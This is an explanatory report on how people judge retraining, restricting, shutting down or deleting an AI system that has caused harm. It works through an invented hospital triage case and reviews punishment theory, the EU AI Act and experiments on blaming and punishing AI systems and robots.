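# How people judge retraining, restricting or shutting down an AI system that has caused harm

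## The remedies and the purposes they can serve

When an AI system causes harm, its developer or a public authority has to decide what to do with it. The options range from further training to destroying the model, and people disagree about which is just. Psychologists study that disagreement with questionnaires, while philosophers and lawyers apply arguments they developed mostly for human offenders. In this report, a remedy is anything that someone does to an AI system because it caused harm. The term does not cover damages a company pays or a prison term for an engineer.

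An invented case helps distinguish the remedies. A hospital's emergency department uses a program that ranks waiting patients by urgency. A 61-year-old woman comes in with nausea and pain between her shoulder blades. The program puts her near the bottom of the list, and three hours later she dies of a heart attack in the waiting room. An inquiry finds that the program learned from old records in which staff had often missed heart attacks without chest pain, so it ranks patients with such heart attacks too low. Forty other hospitals use the same program.

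### What each remedy does to the system

The program exists as a stored model and as a running system. The stored model is a file of numbers, called parameters or weights, that were set during training. The running system, which the nurses use, consists of a computer that has loaded the file, the screen, the patient data the program can read, and the rules about who may rely on it.

In retraining, the developer changes the file by training the model further, say on corrected heart-attack records, until its parameters and rankings differ, and then sends the new file to all the hospitals. Deleting the bad records from the archive would not by itself change the model, because they have already shaped its parameters. *AI Model Disgorgement* (2023), a paper on removing the effects of particular data from a model, describes it as very difficult to determine how any single piece of training data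 affected the finished model. The developer could train a replacement from scratch without the bad records, at much greater cost. With enough foresight, it could instead have trained several smaller models on separate portions of the data and averaged their answers, so that dropping one model would also remove the effects of its portion.

Returning to an earlier version replaces the current file with an older one, without altering either. This helps only if the earlier version lacks the fault, which is doubtful here because the developer probably trained both on the same records. Restriction changes the running system but not the file. For example, a nurse might have to confirm every low ranking, or the program might be barred from ranking patients over fifty.

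Suspension and retirement are both forms of shutdown that stop the running system and leave the stored model unchanged. They differ in what people expect to happen next. A hospital that suspends the program means to decide within days or weeks whether to restart it, whereas a developer that retires a model has no such plan, though it could still restart the model later. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), the AI developer Anthropic promises to keep the weights of every model it has publicly released for at least as long as the company exists. Claude Opus 3 was the first model to go through Anthropic's full retirement process, on January 5, 2026 (*An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*). Anthropic retires models because of the cost of keeping them available, not to remedy harm, but a retirement meant as a remedy would work the same way.

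Deleting a model is final only if every copy is destroyed. *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation* (2023), a study of copyright law, contrasts deletion with storage and finds it exceptionally harsh, because it wastes all the computing used in training. Regulators have nonetheless ordered it. According to the law firm Mintz (2024), the US Federal Trade Commission's settlement with the photo-app company Everalbum gave the company ninety days to destroy any model or algorithm it had developed with illegally collected user data, and the company confirmed in January 2022 that it had done so. The offence was the way Everalbum got its data, and nobody alleged any fault in the model's behaviour.

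The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, has its own list of remedies for high-risk systems. The European Commission's *Essential Services* page gives emergency-department systems that prioritise patients as an example of high-risk AI. According to the Commission's *Article 20* page, a provider that finds its high-risk system does not conform to the Act must bring it into conformity, withdraw it, disable it or recall it. The Commission's *Article 3* page defines withdrawal as keeping a system in the supply chain from reaching the market, while recall covers taking a system out of service where users already have it. These duties will apply to triage systems from December 2, 2027. They apply when a system breaches the Act's rules, whether or not a patient has died, and do not include deletion or anything that resembles punishment.

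### What a response to wrongdoing can be for

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Punishment* (2001, revised 2026) describes legal punishment as something an authority intends to be both burdensome and condemnatory. A parking ticket burdens the driver without condemning anyone. By this standard, a hospital that retrains its program only to get better rankings is not punishing it, but one that deletes the program to denounce it may be trying to punish it.

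Retribution is punishment justified by what the wrongdoer deserves, whether or not it does any good later. Its defenders disagree about why wrongdoers deserve punishment. Some argue that a criminal takes an unfair advantage over everyone who bears the burden of obeying the law, and that punishment removes this advantage. Others argue that the offender owes the victim a moral debt.

Deterrence, prevention by disabling and reform all aim to prevent future harm, but they work by different means, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral Permissibility of Punishment* treats them as separate accounts. Deterrence works through fear of a penalty, in the offender or in anyone else tempted to do the same. Disabling removes the ability to do harm but doesn't change any wish to do it. Reform changes the wrongdoer so that it no longer acts wrongly. Disabling doesn't require blame. For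 example, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that some philosophers who doubt free will would confine dangerous offenders in the way health authorities quarantine people with an infectious disease.

Communication means conveying censure, either to the community or to the offender. The sense of communicative punishment that matters for AI is more demanding, because the punisher tells the wrongdoer that the act was wrong and also aims for the wrongdoer to accept that message. In one influential version, the burden of punishment is a secular penance that focuses the offender's attention on the wrong and serves as an apology.

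Repair for the victim includes compensation and restorative justice, in which victim and offender meet to discuss what happened and how to put it right. Money can make up for the material loss. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that the wrong itself also needs repair, which requires the offender to acknowledge it with repentance.

### Remedies against purposes

The table assesses the remedies for a system like the triage program, which nobody has good reason to think can suffer.

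| Remedy | Retribution | Deterrence | Disabling | Reform | Communication | Repair for the victim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | No known burden on the system | Slight, through the developer's costs | Only as a result of reform | Yes, if the training works | Admits that the rankings were wrong | Protects later patients only |
| Return to an earlier version | No known burden | Slight | Yes, if the earlier version lacks the fault | No: a different model takes over | Weak | Protects later patients only |
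| Restriction | No known burden | Some, if the developer loses sales | Yes, as far as the limits hold | No | Marks out what the system may not do | Protects later patients only |
| Suspension | No known burden | Some, through lost sales | Yes, while it lasts | No | Public and quick | Gives time for an inquiry |
| Retirement, model kept | No known burden | Considerable, through the developer | Yes, until someone restarts it | No | Public | Keeps the evidence |
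| Deletion | Only if the system has something to lose | Strongest, through the developer | Yes, for good | No | The most emphatic | May destroy the evidence |

An AI system differs most from a person in the reform column. A prisoner on a rehabilitation course gives up time and liberty, and may not change. Retraining alters the system's parameters directly, so it requires no cooperation, and as far as anyone knows it involves nothing unpleasant. One new file reforms the program in forty-one hospitals at once. A single prison sentence can burden, disable and perhaps reform a human offender, so a member of the public who asks for prison might want any of these, while someone who asks for retraining is asking for reform and very little else. Checking whether the retraining has worked is a technical matter that requires much more testing than one rerun of the fatal case.

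Deletion can deter even if the triage program fears nothing, because the loss falls on the developer. The program, unlike a person put to death, has no plans that would be cut short. *Position* (2026), a paper on infringement in AI training, argues that a company that must delete only its unlawfully acquired data, and may keep the model, gains from breaking the rules, so the remedy must extend to the model. This argument is weaker in the hospital case, because the developer did not set out to gain from mis-ranking patients. Fear of deletion might also lead other developers to hide faults.

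Storage has no human counterpart either. Unlike a prisoner released after ten years, a model restarted after ten years has lost nothing. The woman's family may dislike knowing that the program still exists, but the stored model is the best evidence of why it ranked her so low, and their lawyers could not examine it if it were deleted.

A triage program cannot understand censure, so communicative punishment in the demanding sense is impossible, and any message a remedy sends goes to the family and the public instead. *Till I can get my satisfaction* (2025), a paper on the public's desire to punish AI, concedes that punishing an AI amounts to "shouting into the void" but argues that it can still help satisfy victims.

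### Effective, deserved, satisfying

Studies often conflate three separate questions about a remedy: whether it is effective, whether it is deserved, and whether it leaves people feeling that justice was done. The hospital can measure effectiveness by counting how many patients with unusual heart attacks the program still ranks too low after retraining. Counting cannot show whether the remedy is deserved, which requires an argument about whether a program can be at fault at all. If it cannot, people may want punishment that nobody deserves, which philosophers call a retribution gap. The feeling that justice was done, or justice satisfaction, is a psychological fact about the family and the public, and researchers measure it by asking them.

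The answers can differ. Retraining might fix the fault but leave the widower furious. Deletion might console him, but it might not protect anyone if the hospital then buys a rival program trained on the same records. Responses to a survey item such as "should the system be punished?" can reflect any of the three, depending on what the person takes "punished" to mean.

### How experiments measure these judgements

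Most of the evidence on public opinion comes from vignette experiments, in which participants read a short invented story and answer questions on rating scales. Researchers write several versions of the story that differ in one or two details and assign participants to them at random, so the groups differ only by chance in age, politics or temperament. If the groups' answers differ by more than chance would explain, the changed detail is the likely cause.

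Lima, Cha and colleagues (2020), in *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems*, ran an experiment with 3,315 US residents. Each participant read about one harmful act, in medicine or in war, by an AI program, a robot or a human, acting either autonomously or under human supervision. Participants then rated the agent's responsibility, its awareness and the punishment it should get on four-point scales. Those who read about an AI program or robot also rated, on a five-point scale, how far they agreed that punishing it would serve retribution, deterrence or reform. Because the researchers asked about both punishment and its purposes, they could see that on average these participants wanted some punishment even though they disagreed that it would serve retribution or deterrence.

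An effect size measures how large a difference is, not how confident one can be that it exists. Human agents received a mean responsibility rating of 2.34 and machines 1.48. Dividing that gap by the standard deviation, the typical distance of individual answers from their mean, gives about 0.8, which psychologists conventionally count as large. Lima and colleagues instead report partial eta squared, which is the variation associated with one factor divided by the sum of that variation and the variation the experiment leaves unexplained. It was 0.35 for the type of agent and 0.01 for autonomy. The autonomy result was still statistically significant because, with more than three thousand participants, even a tiny difference can be distinguished from chance.

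Participants were randomly assigned to judge a machine or a human being, but only those who judged a machine had already answered questions about whether punishing it would do any good. Answering those questions first may explain some of the gap between judgments of humans and machines. The participants came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, although a replication with a demographically representative sample of 244 supported the findings. The answers of people paid a small fee to read a paragraph about a death are also a poor guide to what a bereaved husband would want, or to what a voter would still want a year later.

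A punishment rating measures how much punishment someone wants, but not which remedies they would count as punishment. The mean rating can also hide disagreement. Ratings for machines had a mean of 1.42 and a standard deviation of 1.28, whereas an even spread over the four points would have given a standard deviation of only about 1.12. The answers must therefore have gathered towards the two ends of the scale, with many participants wanting no punishment and many wanting a great deal, rather than most sharing a mild wish to punish.

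## How people divide blame between an AI system and its makers

The remedy people want probably depends on whom they blame. In the hospital case, they could blame the triage program, the developer that trained it on bad records, the hospital that relied on it, or all three. Blame is the judgement that an agent is at fault, and people tend to reach it in steps. They consider what caused the harm, whether the agent intended it, whether the agent could have prevented it, and whether the agent has the kind of mind that can be at fault. Their answer at each step can change when the agent is a machine instead of a person.

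### Cause and intention

The program's low ranking kept the woman in the waiting room, so it helped to cause her death. But a worn brake can also cause a death without being at fault. Kneer and Christen (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, asked participants how far an AI system was causally responsible for some deaths and, separately, how far it was morally responsible. The average answers differed, so participants were probably not using "morally responsible" to mean "the cause".

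How much people blame someone for causing harm depends heavily on whether the person seems to have intended it. For *How Humans Judge Machines* (2021), Hidalgo, Orghian and colleagues gave 5,904 people in the United States short stories in which either a human or a machine did the same thing. The machines included self-driving cars, hiring programs and camera systems, and 150 to 200 people read each version of a story. Across dozens of stories, people judged a machine's action mainly by how harmful it seemed. When they judged a human, the weight they gave to harm depended on how intentional the act seemed.

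Hidalgo and colleagues also found that people saw human acts as either strongly intended or hardly intended at all, but rated machines' intentions within a narrow range. People therefore excuse a human driver more readily than a self-driving car for hitting someone by accident, but judge the machine less harshly when the act looks deliberate. In *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations* (2021), 198 participants also blamed automated cars more than human drivers for the same mistakes. Cars may be a special case, because according to *The Double Standard of Ownership* (2025), people often blame self-driving cars more than human drivers but blame artificial agents in general less than humans.

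*Blaming Humans and Machines* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2023) reports three studies with 1,153 US residents, including a test close to the hospital case. In one study, a hiring program turned down a job applicant. In the other two, a hospital's AI system classed an emergency patient as non-critical, and after eight hours the patient either received medication or died. Some participants read no explanation of the system's decision, while others read that the patient had no pre-existing conditions or that the system had based its decision on the patient's sex or race. The table shows average blame among the 538 participants in the last study, on a scale from 0 (none) to 6 (extreme).

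| What participants read | AI system | Developer | Hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 3.05 | 3.88 | 4.65 |
| Medical explanation | 3.19 | 4.02 | 4.69 |
| Discriminatory explanation | 3.17 | 4.88 | 4.93 |
| Patient received medication | 2.74 | 4.02 | 4.35 |
| Patient died | 3.54 | 4.47 | 5.17 |

An ordinary explanation did not meaningfully change how much people blamed anyone. This counts against the proposal that AI systems should explain themselves so that people can hold the right humans responsible. When the explanation was discriminatory, people blamed the developer a full point more but the system hardly any more, perhaps because they doubt that a program can be prejudiced.

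The effect of the patient's death is harder to interpret. It added 0.80 points to the AI's blame and 0.82 to the hospital's, which fits the finding that people judge machines by outcomes. Lima and colleagues describe the effect on the AI's blame as small because they measure it against the spread of the answers, and participants disagreed far more about the AI than about the hospital.

### Control

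Moral philosophy and Western criminal law share the principle that people are at fault only for what they could control. A driver who has her car checked regularly is not to blame if a wheel comes off. When a system learns, it can seem that no one is at fault, because the program had no control over its training records and the developer could not foresee every ranking. The philosopher John Danaher argues that people will still want to punish somebody.

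Kneer and Christen asked 307 participants in the United States, Japan and Germany to read about a general who sends an aircraft to attack a factory. The pilot instead bombs a column of surrendering soldiers. Some participants read that the pilot was an experienced human, and others that it was an AI system able to make its own decisions. Both groups thought the bombing was about equally wrong.

Participants held the AI pilot less responsible than the human one, by 0.62 standard deviations in the United States, 0.80 in Japan and 1.22 in Germany. Even so, the AI's average rating was above the middle of the seven-point scale in the United States and Germany, which is a lot of responsibility for something that philosophers mostly agree cannot have any. The general's rating moved the other way. It was between 0.58 and 0.73 standard deviations higher when he had sent the AI. (Kneer and Christen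 write in their discussion that people partly excuse the human commander of an autonomous system, but their own ratings show the opposite.)

When Kneer and Christen averaged the ratings of the pilot and the general, they found no significant difference between the human and AI versions. The general seems to have taken on the responsibility that the pilot lost. But the study had only about a hundred people per country, so it could have missed a modest difference. All three countries are also rich, industrialised democracies.

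Other researchers have also found that blame shifts towards people higher up. Hidalgo and colleagues report that delegating work to AI tends to concentrate responsibility at the top of the chain of command. In *Distributing Blame Among Multiple Entities When Autonomous Technologies Cause Harm* (2024), participants read about harm caused by self-driving cars and robot soldiers. They blamed the manufacturer and the technology company's executives more when the human driver or soldier was less involved in the harm.

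Even when people know who or what made the decisions, they do not always agree on who is responsible. Respondents in *Autonomous surgical robotic systems and the liability dilemma* (2022) judged who was responsible when robot-assisted surgery harmed a patient. When the surgeon made the decisions, 48.9% of answers named the surgeon. When the robot carried out the surgeon's plan and malfunctioned, 63.4% named the manufacturer, though the malfunction alone could explain that. When the robot made most of the decisions, 39.5% named the surgeon, 25.1% the manufacturer and 21.3% the hospital.

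People also disagree about how much control a program has over itself. Lima and colleagues asked participants to explain their ratings in writing. Those who mentioned the system's programming blamed the AI about one point less than others did, and its developer half a point more. To try to change this belief, the researchers told some participants in one sentence that the system had learned from past cases without explicit rules. This barely changed how autonomous participants thought the system was and had no detectable effect on blame. Beliefs about autonomy may still affect blame, since one sentence is a weak intervention. But a developer probably cannot settle the public's view of a program just by mentioning that it was trained and not hand-coded.

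### Perceived mind

Mind perception is the degree to which people credit something with thought, intention and feeling. Psychologists usually measure two parts of it, agency (thinking, planning and deciding) and experience (feeling). A human-like appearance alone can affect blame. *Anthropomorphism-based causal and responsibility attributions to robots* (2023) describes an earlier experiment in which people blamed a human-like robot more than a machine-like one for a failed task.

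Joo (2024), in *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, began with five stories based on real incidents, including one about photo software that labelled Black people as gorillas. Her 180 participants divided 100% of the responsibility among the AI, its programmer, the company and the government. They gave the AI 7.8%, the programmer 40.5% and the company 34.8%. They rated the AI as having little agency (2.54 on a seven-point scale) and hardly any experience (1.57). Each additional point of perceived mind was associated with 3.8 percentage points more responsibility for the AI.

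People who see minds in machines may also differ from others in other ways, so Joo's second study varied how the AI was described. The 163 participants read about an AI that had put high-status people first in line for vaccines, or one that had censored important news. In half the stories, Joo gave the AI a personality. The vaccine AI, for example, was described as Tay, a tall 30-year-old man who likes hiking and coffee, owns a dog and loves Star Wars. These details are irrelevant to who should get a vaccine, but adding a personality raised the AI's fault rating from 2.36 to 3.03 out of 7.

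In a third study, 101 participants read about an AI that showed violent videos to a three-year-old. When Joo named the AI Tony, gave it a guitar and described it as able to make intentional decisions, its share of responsibility rose from 5.8% to 10.2%. Because the description changed both the AI's charm and its stated abilities, the study doesn't show which of them raised its share. The share was small in both cases, and part of it was compulsory because participants had to give every party at least 1%.

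Joo collected these answers in January and February 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. People who now talk to chatbots every day may credit AI with more of a mind than her participants did. If so, her results imply that they would also blame it more.

### Whether blaming the AI lets the company off

Critics worry that companies will use AI systems as scapegoats. In 2020, Stanford Medical Center left nearly all of its 1,300-plus resident physicians out of its first round of Covid vaccines, and its leaders blamed a "very complex" algorithm. Joo recounts that some of the protesting doctors held signs that read "We don't trust them" while chanting "Algorithm sucks".

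Whether blaming the AI reduces blame on the company seems to depend partly on how researchers ask. When Joo's participants had to divide 100% of the blame, calling the AI Tony lowered the company's share from 29.5% to 23.2%. With a fixed total, any increase in the AI's share has to reduce another party's. When participants instead rated each party separately, giving the AI a personality did not lower the company's rating, which went from 5.63 to 6.04 out of 7, a rise that could easily be chance. The fall in the company's share is also uncertain, because Joo tested only for a change in the direction she had predicted. In a test for a change in either direction, neither that fall nor the rise in the AI's share would have reached the usual threshold for statistical significance.

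Separate ratings collected by Lima and colleagues suggest that people who blame an AI more also blame its developer more. Participants whose written reasons treated the machine as a proper target of blame rated the AI's blame 1.77 points higher than others did, and the developer's 0.33 points higher. Participants who rejected the idea of blaming a machine, if anything, blamed the developer slightly less. These are correlations, and someone who has just given the AI a high rating will naturally write that the AI is to blame. Still, if people were blaming the machine instead of the developer, the developer's blame rating should have been lower. *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming* (2024) describes a similar earlier finding, in which people gave more blame to both the automation and its designers for an automated car crash than for an equally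 severe crash caused by a human.

The way researchers ask about blame does not always affect the result. In the experiments in *Distributing Blame Among Multiple Entities When Autonomous Technologies Cause Harm*, blame moved to manufacturers and executives whether participants rated each party or divided a total. But those experiments varied how involved the humans were, not how human the machine seemed. Separate ratings may also influence each other. *The Double Standard of Ownership* points out that people who judge several parties in one sitting may compare them, and that someone asked about a single party might blame it more. Readers of a news report that mentions only the algorithm are in roughly that position.

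Chen and Xie (2026), in *The Alignment Target Problem*, did almost the reverse of Joo by drawing attention to the makers. In August 2025 they gave 1,002 US adults a story about a runaway mine train that will kill four miners unless someone diverts it towards one. Some participants read about a human repairman at the switch, and others about an advanced repair robot. Some of those who read about the robot were also told that the company's engineers had programmed it. A further group judged the engineers for programming the robot to divert the train.

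Whether they judged the repairman or the robot, 71.1% of participants said diverting the train was permissible. When the story mentioned the engineers, only 61.8% said the robot could permissibly divert the train, and 62.9% said the engineers could permissibly program it to do so. The share who thought the robot should divert the train also fell, from 78.7% to 68.3%, and 65.3% thought the engineers should program it to do so. Chen and Xie suggest this may be because programming turns one tragic exception into a standing policy, or because people object to letting a machine make such a decision at all.

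This experiment bears on scapegoating only indirectly, because Chen and Xie asked what was permissible and what should be done, not who was to blame. But mentioning the engineers made people stricter about the robot too.

On present evidence, people who blame an AI do not generally forgive its maker. The worry that the AI will become a scapegoat is strongest where there is a fixed amount to divide, as when several parties share the cost of compensating a family. An AI system has no money, so any share that a court or an insurer assigned to it would go unpaid. Companies may also be blamed but escape punishment. Kneer and Christen cite a finding from *Hiding Behind Machines* (2022) that superiors evade punishment more easily when they delegate a task to a machine than to a person.

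### Blame as a sign of what failed

Even misplaced blame may be useful. Killoran and Park (2026), in *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm*, agree that an AI system cannot be responsible, because it lacks intention and moral understanding and cannot make amends. But they want institutions to treat public blame of AI as evidence about where the people and organisations around it have failed.

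On their account, the right response depends on what the complaint is about. A widower who says that nobody can tell him how the program works is complaining about a lack of transparency. A nurse who says that the program would not let her overrule it is complaining about a loss of human control, and the hospital should restore her authority. Someone who says that a hospital should never let a machine do this is condemning a breach of shared standards. A technical repair alone will not answer that complaint, and the hospital must also reconsider its rules for using the program.

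Killoran and Park's main example is a 2023 lawsuit against the insurer UnitedHealth by families of deceased patients. The families allege that a program called nH Predict denied care that doctors had approved, and that the company knew 90% of the program's denials were wrong but counted on fewer than 1% of patients appealing. UnitedHealth denies wrongdoing and says human reviewers made every coverage decision, using the program only as a guide. Killoran and Park think anger at nH Predict should lead investigators to ask who chose to deploy it and what those people knew.

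That is sensible advice, but Killoran and Park's opinion article does not test whether complaints lead investigators to the real fault. The experiments give some reason for caution. Joo raised blame of an AI by giving it a dog and a favourite film, so blame can change even when the failure stays the same. In the studies by Lima and colleagues, whether a decision was discriminatory barely affected how much people blamed the AI and mainly affected how much they blamed the developer. A hospital that monitored only complaints about its program might therefore miss discrimination. Killoran and Park's proposal avoids part of this problem because it relies on what people say, not on how strongly they say it.

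### Faults that retraining cannot reach

Retraining can correct a fault in the system but doesn't change how the company works. Suppose the developer sold the triage program without checking how it ranked heart-attack patients who had no chest pain. Retraining on corrected records could fix those rankings in all forty-one hospitals. But the developer would still not be checking its products this way, and its next one, perhaps for strokes, could reach hospitals with the same kind of fault. A fine or a duty to test might change the developer's habits, but would not by itself stop the current program from ranking patients too low.

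The hospital may have failed in a different way if its staff left the ranking unchanged for three hours without looking at the woman again. A restriction requiring a nurse to confirm every low ranking would address that failure.

If the UnitedHealth allegations are true, the model's faults are easier to separate from the company's. A more accurate model would lead to fewer wrongful denials of care, but whoever decided to keep using the old one because so few people appealed would still be responsible for that decision.

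Participants in the last study by Lima and colleagues blamed the hospital more than either the AI or its developer in every version of the story. They also rated each party's responsibility for making sure the decision was correct, giving the AI 3.27 out of 6, the developer 4.33 and the hospital 4.93. A hospital that announced only that the developer had retrained the program would probably not address most of the blame people place on it.

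## Whether people want an AI system punished or corrected

Someone can blame the triage program for the woman's death without wanting it punished. Her widower might want the developer only to retrain it, or he might want it deleted even if the retrained version ranked every patient correctly. Researchers know much less about such wishes than about blame. In one large survey, Americans said how much they wanted to punish a machine and what they thought punishment would achieve. In a few smaller studies, people dealt with a robot or a computer and could penalise it or say what it deserved. None of these studies offered a choice between retraining and shutdown, so they give only indirect evidence about either remedy.

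### What people expect punishment to achieve

In a survey experiment, Lima and colleagues asked 3,315 US residents to judge a harmful act by an AI program, a robot or a human in medicine or war. On a scale from 0 to 3, participants assigned humans an average punishment of 2.41 and machines 1.42. Punishment did not differ notably between programs and robots. Participants punished autonomous agents slightly more than supervised ones, but autonomy had a much smaller effect than the type of agent (partial eta squared of 0.01 against 0.16).

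Participants also rated how aware the agent was of its actions, giving humans 1.92 and machines 0.54. Criminal law generally requires a guilty state of mind, but these participants wanted moderate punishment for machines they considered barely aware of their actions.

Participants who judged a machine first answered general questions about AI programs and robots, on a five-point scale where negative numbers mean disagreement. The questions covered the three purposes of punishment and two things a machine would need before a court could punish it. It would need assets to pay compensation, and some physical independence, without which a criminal penalty is hard to imagine. The table shows the average answers and how strongly each answer correlated with the amount of punishment the same people later chose.

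| Belief about AI programs and robots | Average answer | Correlation with punishment wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Reform is possible | +0.55 | −0.02 |
| Punishment would deter them | −0.75 | 0.34 |
| Punishment would achieve retribution | −0.89 | 0.28 |
| They should be able to hold assets | −0.96 | 0.11 |
| They should have physical independence | −0.55 | 0.21 |

A correlation (r) runs from −1 to 1, and its square is the share of the variation in one answer that goes along with variation in the other. That share is about 12% for deterrence, 8% for retribution and practically nothing for reform. All three correlations are based on the answers of 1,713 people, enough for even a correlation of 0.05 to be statistically significant, so the result for reform is not due to too few participants.

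The people most confident that punishment would reform a machine wanted to punish it no more than anyone else did. This counts against Lima and colleagues' own suggestion that reform may be the crucial component of the desire to punish machines, since on that view these people should have wanted the most punishment. *Till I can get my satisfaction* likewise interprets the survey as showing that people see punishing AI as mainly reformative. That fairly describes what participants expected on average, but people may expect a punishment to have some effect without wanting it for that reason.

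The correlation between believing that machines can reform and wanting them punished was not clearly negative, so the figures don't support treating correction and punishment as rival attitudes. Two people can agree that a hospital's triage program will learn from corrected records while only one of them wants it punished. Persuading the public that the program can learn may therefore not make anyone less punitive.

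How far we can rely on the reform result depends on how participants understood the question. Lima and colleagues first describe it as asking whether punishment would reform the machine, but they report the answers as showing that people thought machines could learn from their wrongful actions. These beliefs are different, because the triage program can learn from corrected records whether or not anyone punishes it. If participants had only the ability to learn in mind, we can infer little about punishment from their average of +0.55, and the missing correlation is less surprising.

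The deterrence question was about deterring the AI itself, so participants could not say that they wanted to punish it to make other developers more careful. Lima and colleagues acknowledge this possible motive, and add that punishing an AI could teach humans that an act is wrong, which reprogramming it would not do. It is not known how many participants had either aim.

The retribution answers are ambiguous too. People might give a low rating because they don't want revenge on a machine or because they think it is impossible, and those who think it is impossible may still want it badly. Participants also gave their opinions about purposes in the abstract before reading about a harm, so the low ratings may reflect a calm general view and the punishment ratings a reaction to a particular victim. Lima and colleagues acknowledge that people may also have adjusted some answers to make them consistent.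 This would have hidden part of the contradiction between wanting punishment and doubting its use, and it could have produced part of the correlations for deterrence and retribution.

Lima and colleagues suggest that explaining why punishing machines is pointless might lead people to reject it. They did not test this, and judging by their figures, the effect would be limited. On average, participants wanted about 0.36 points more punishment for each additional point in their rating of how well it would deter the machine. If this relation were entirely causal, which is a generous assumption, and an information campaign brought everyone down to the lowest possible deterrence rating, the average punishment wanted for machines would fall from 1.42 to about 1.0, so people would still want a fair amount of it.

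### Paying to penalise a computer

Participants lose no money by giving ratings, but Ferdig and Mishra (2004) gave people a chance to penalise a computer at their own expense. According to *Till I can get my satisfaction*, a computer program in their experiment awarded participants an unfair share of a common fund. When participants discovered this, they were willing to give up some of their own reward if the computer also got less. They later recognised that money has no meaning for a computer.

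Economists study similar behaviour between people with the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and the other can accept the offer or reject it, which leaves both with nothing. Responders tend to reject offers below about 30% of the total, even though a small sum is better than nothing. One prominent theory is that they do so out of anger. These rejection rates may not hold when people play against machines. Swiderska, Krumhuber and Kappas (2023), whose participants played only against computers, note that earlier studies suggest clear differences in how people respond to humans and to computers.

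*Till I can get my satisfaction* contrasts the impulsive conduct in Ferdig and Mishra's experiment with the considered opinions in the survey. The contrast is incomplete because the survey participants also wanted a punishment whose usefulness they doubted. But Ferdig and Mishra's participants punished the computer at their own expense, and later agreed, on reflection, that the penalty could not have mattered to it. A questionnaire about the purposes of punishment would probably not have revealed this.

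It is less clear why they paid. Some may have objected to getting less than a computer, and reducing the computer's share narrows that gap whether or not it punishes anything. Others may have been thinking of the programmer. Taking money from the computer also wouldn't help someone who only wanted the program to divide funds fairly in future. The experiment is good evidence that people will penalise a machine when they cannot gain by it, but not that they would rather penalise it than have it corrected. The harm was also at most a few lost dollars.

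### Punishment as a way of teaching

Punishing a machine can also be a way to correct it. *Till I can get my satisfaction* distinguishes legal punishment from conditioning, in which a teacher follows each wrong response with something negative to make that response less frequent. For a machine, this might be minus points or a loss of power.

In one experiment, people played a learning game with a robot and had to restrict its energy supply after each wrong answer. The researchers used the severity of the restriction as a measure of aggression. Before the game, they reminded some participants of the threat that robots might pose and led some to feel powerful. Participants were harsher on a virtual robot than on one that was physically present, except when they had been both reminded of the threat and made to feel powerful. Those who saw more of a mind in the robot treated it more gently if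 they had not been reminded of the threat, but more harshly if they had.

None of these factors changes how much correction a wrong answer needs. The participants' task was to teach, but the penalties they chose depended partly on how they felt about robots. In an earlier experiment on praise and punishment, people likewise punished the most human-like and animal-like robots less and praised them more, though they treated very machine-like robots the same as a computer or a human partner.

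The survey participants wanted about as much punishment for AI programs as for robots, although the earlier results might suggest harsher treatment for something without a body, such as a triage program. Participants may have treated the two alike because they only read about the robots and never met one.

In *Punishable AI*, Rossmy, Völkel and colleagues (2020) told 20 people, nearly all of them students, that a six-legged, insect-like robot was learning to walk along a marked path, though it actually moved at random. Each time it stepped over the edge, the participant had to punish it, first by scolding it, later by shining a torch at its light sensor, and finally by breaking one of its legs. The robot trembled when a participant dazzled it or broke a leg. Participants saw the three punishments as very different, although Rossmy and colleagues point out that a learning machine would receive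 them all in the same way, as a signal to interpret as negative feedback.

In video recordings of 19 participants, nobody refused to scold or dazzle the robot. Three stopped when they had to break one of its legs, and the other sixteen continued until the robot no longer worked. Many laughed nervously or hesitated. In interviews, ten participants thought that dazzling the robot had improved its walking, although it had learned nothing. Only one thought that breaking its legs had helped, and six thought that it had made the walking worse.

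In a study by Rossmy and colleagues, sixteen people broke the legs of a robot they were supposed to be teaching to walk, and hardly any of them thought it helped. When a participant hesitated, the experimenter told them to continue or said that the robot needed punishment in order to learn. The researchers modelled this loosely on Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, in which an instructor told people to give someone electric shocks. The broken legs are therefore evidence of obedience at least as much as of a wish to punish. Participants may also have guessed, correctly, that the researchers could repair the robot.

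The interviews reveal more about what people prefer. Eleven participants thought other ways of teaching were more promising than punishment, and one proposed motivating the robot with positive stimuli. Seven could imagine using punishment if the robot really learned from it. Twelve felt sorry for the robot, and eleven were reluctant to break its legs because they did not want to destroy something people had spent time and money on.

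Of the studies described here, this one comes closest to comparing correction with destruction, and most of the reasons participants gave favour correction. But the robot had only strayed from a path, and people whose relative has died might care much less about wasting a developer's work.

### A robot that admits it was wrong

A human offender who admits the wrong and shows remorse often gets a milder punishment. Lee, Ruijten and colleagues (2021), in *People May Punish, Not Blame, Robots*, studied how people respond when a robot does the same. A small humanoid robot told participants that it had let a runaway mine train kill four miners when it could have diverted the train towards one. Lee and colleagues had the robot make this choice because people expect robots to save the greater number.

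Half the participants heard the robot describe the deaths matter-of-factly. For the other half, it looked down, its eyes turned blue, and it said it felt guilty and ashamed. The researchers ran the experiment three times, once with 108 Americans and once with 106 Dutch people, who all watched videos online, and once with another 106 Dutch participants, who each sat alone with the robot in a laboratory.

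Participants rated how much blame and punishment the robot deserved for the miners' deaths, on scales from 1 (none) to 7 (the maximum). The Americans who watched online gave it 3.13 for blame and 2.64 for punishment, and the Dutch who watched online gave it 2.59 and 2.18. Both groups wanted only a little punishment and gave slightly more blame than punishment. The paper's title suggests the reverse, but it comes from a different analysis. Online, how much mind participants saw in the robot helped predict how much they wanted to punish it, but was not a statistically significant predictor of how much they blamed it.

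Lee and colleagues' figures give little support to their conclusion that people may punish a robot because it seems to lack feelings. In a further analysis of the American answers, which also took account of what participants would have done themselves, people who thought the robot had more feeling wanted more punishment for it, while those who thought it better at thinking and planning wanted less. Dutch online participants who gave the robot an average rating for thinking and planning also wanted more punishment the more feeling they saw in it. This link was weaker, and could reverse, among those who rated its thinking and planning more highly.

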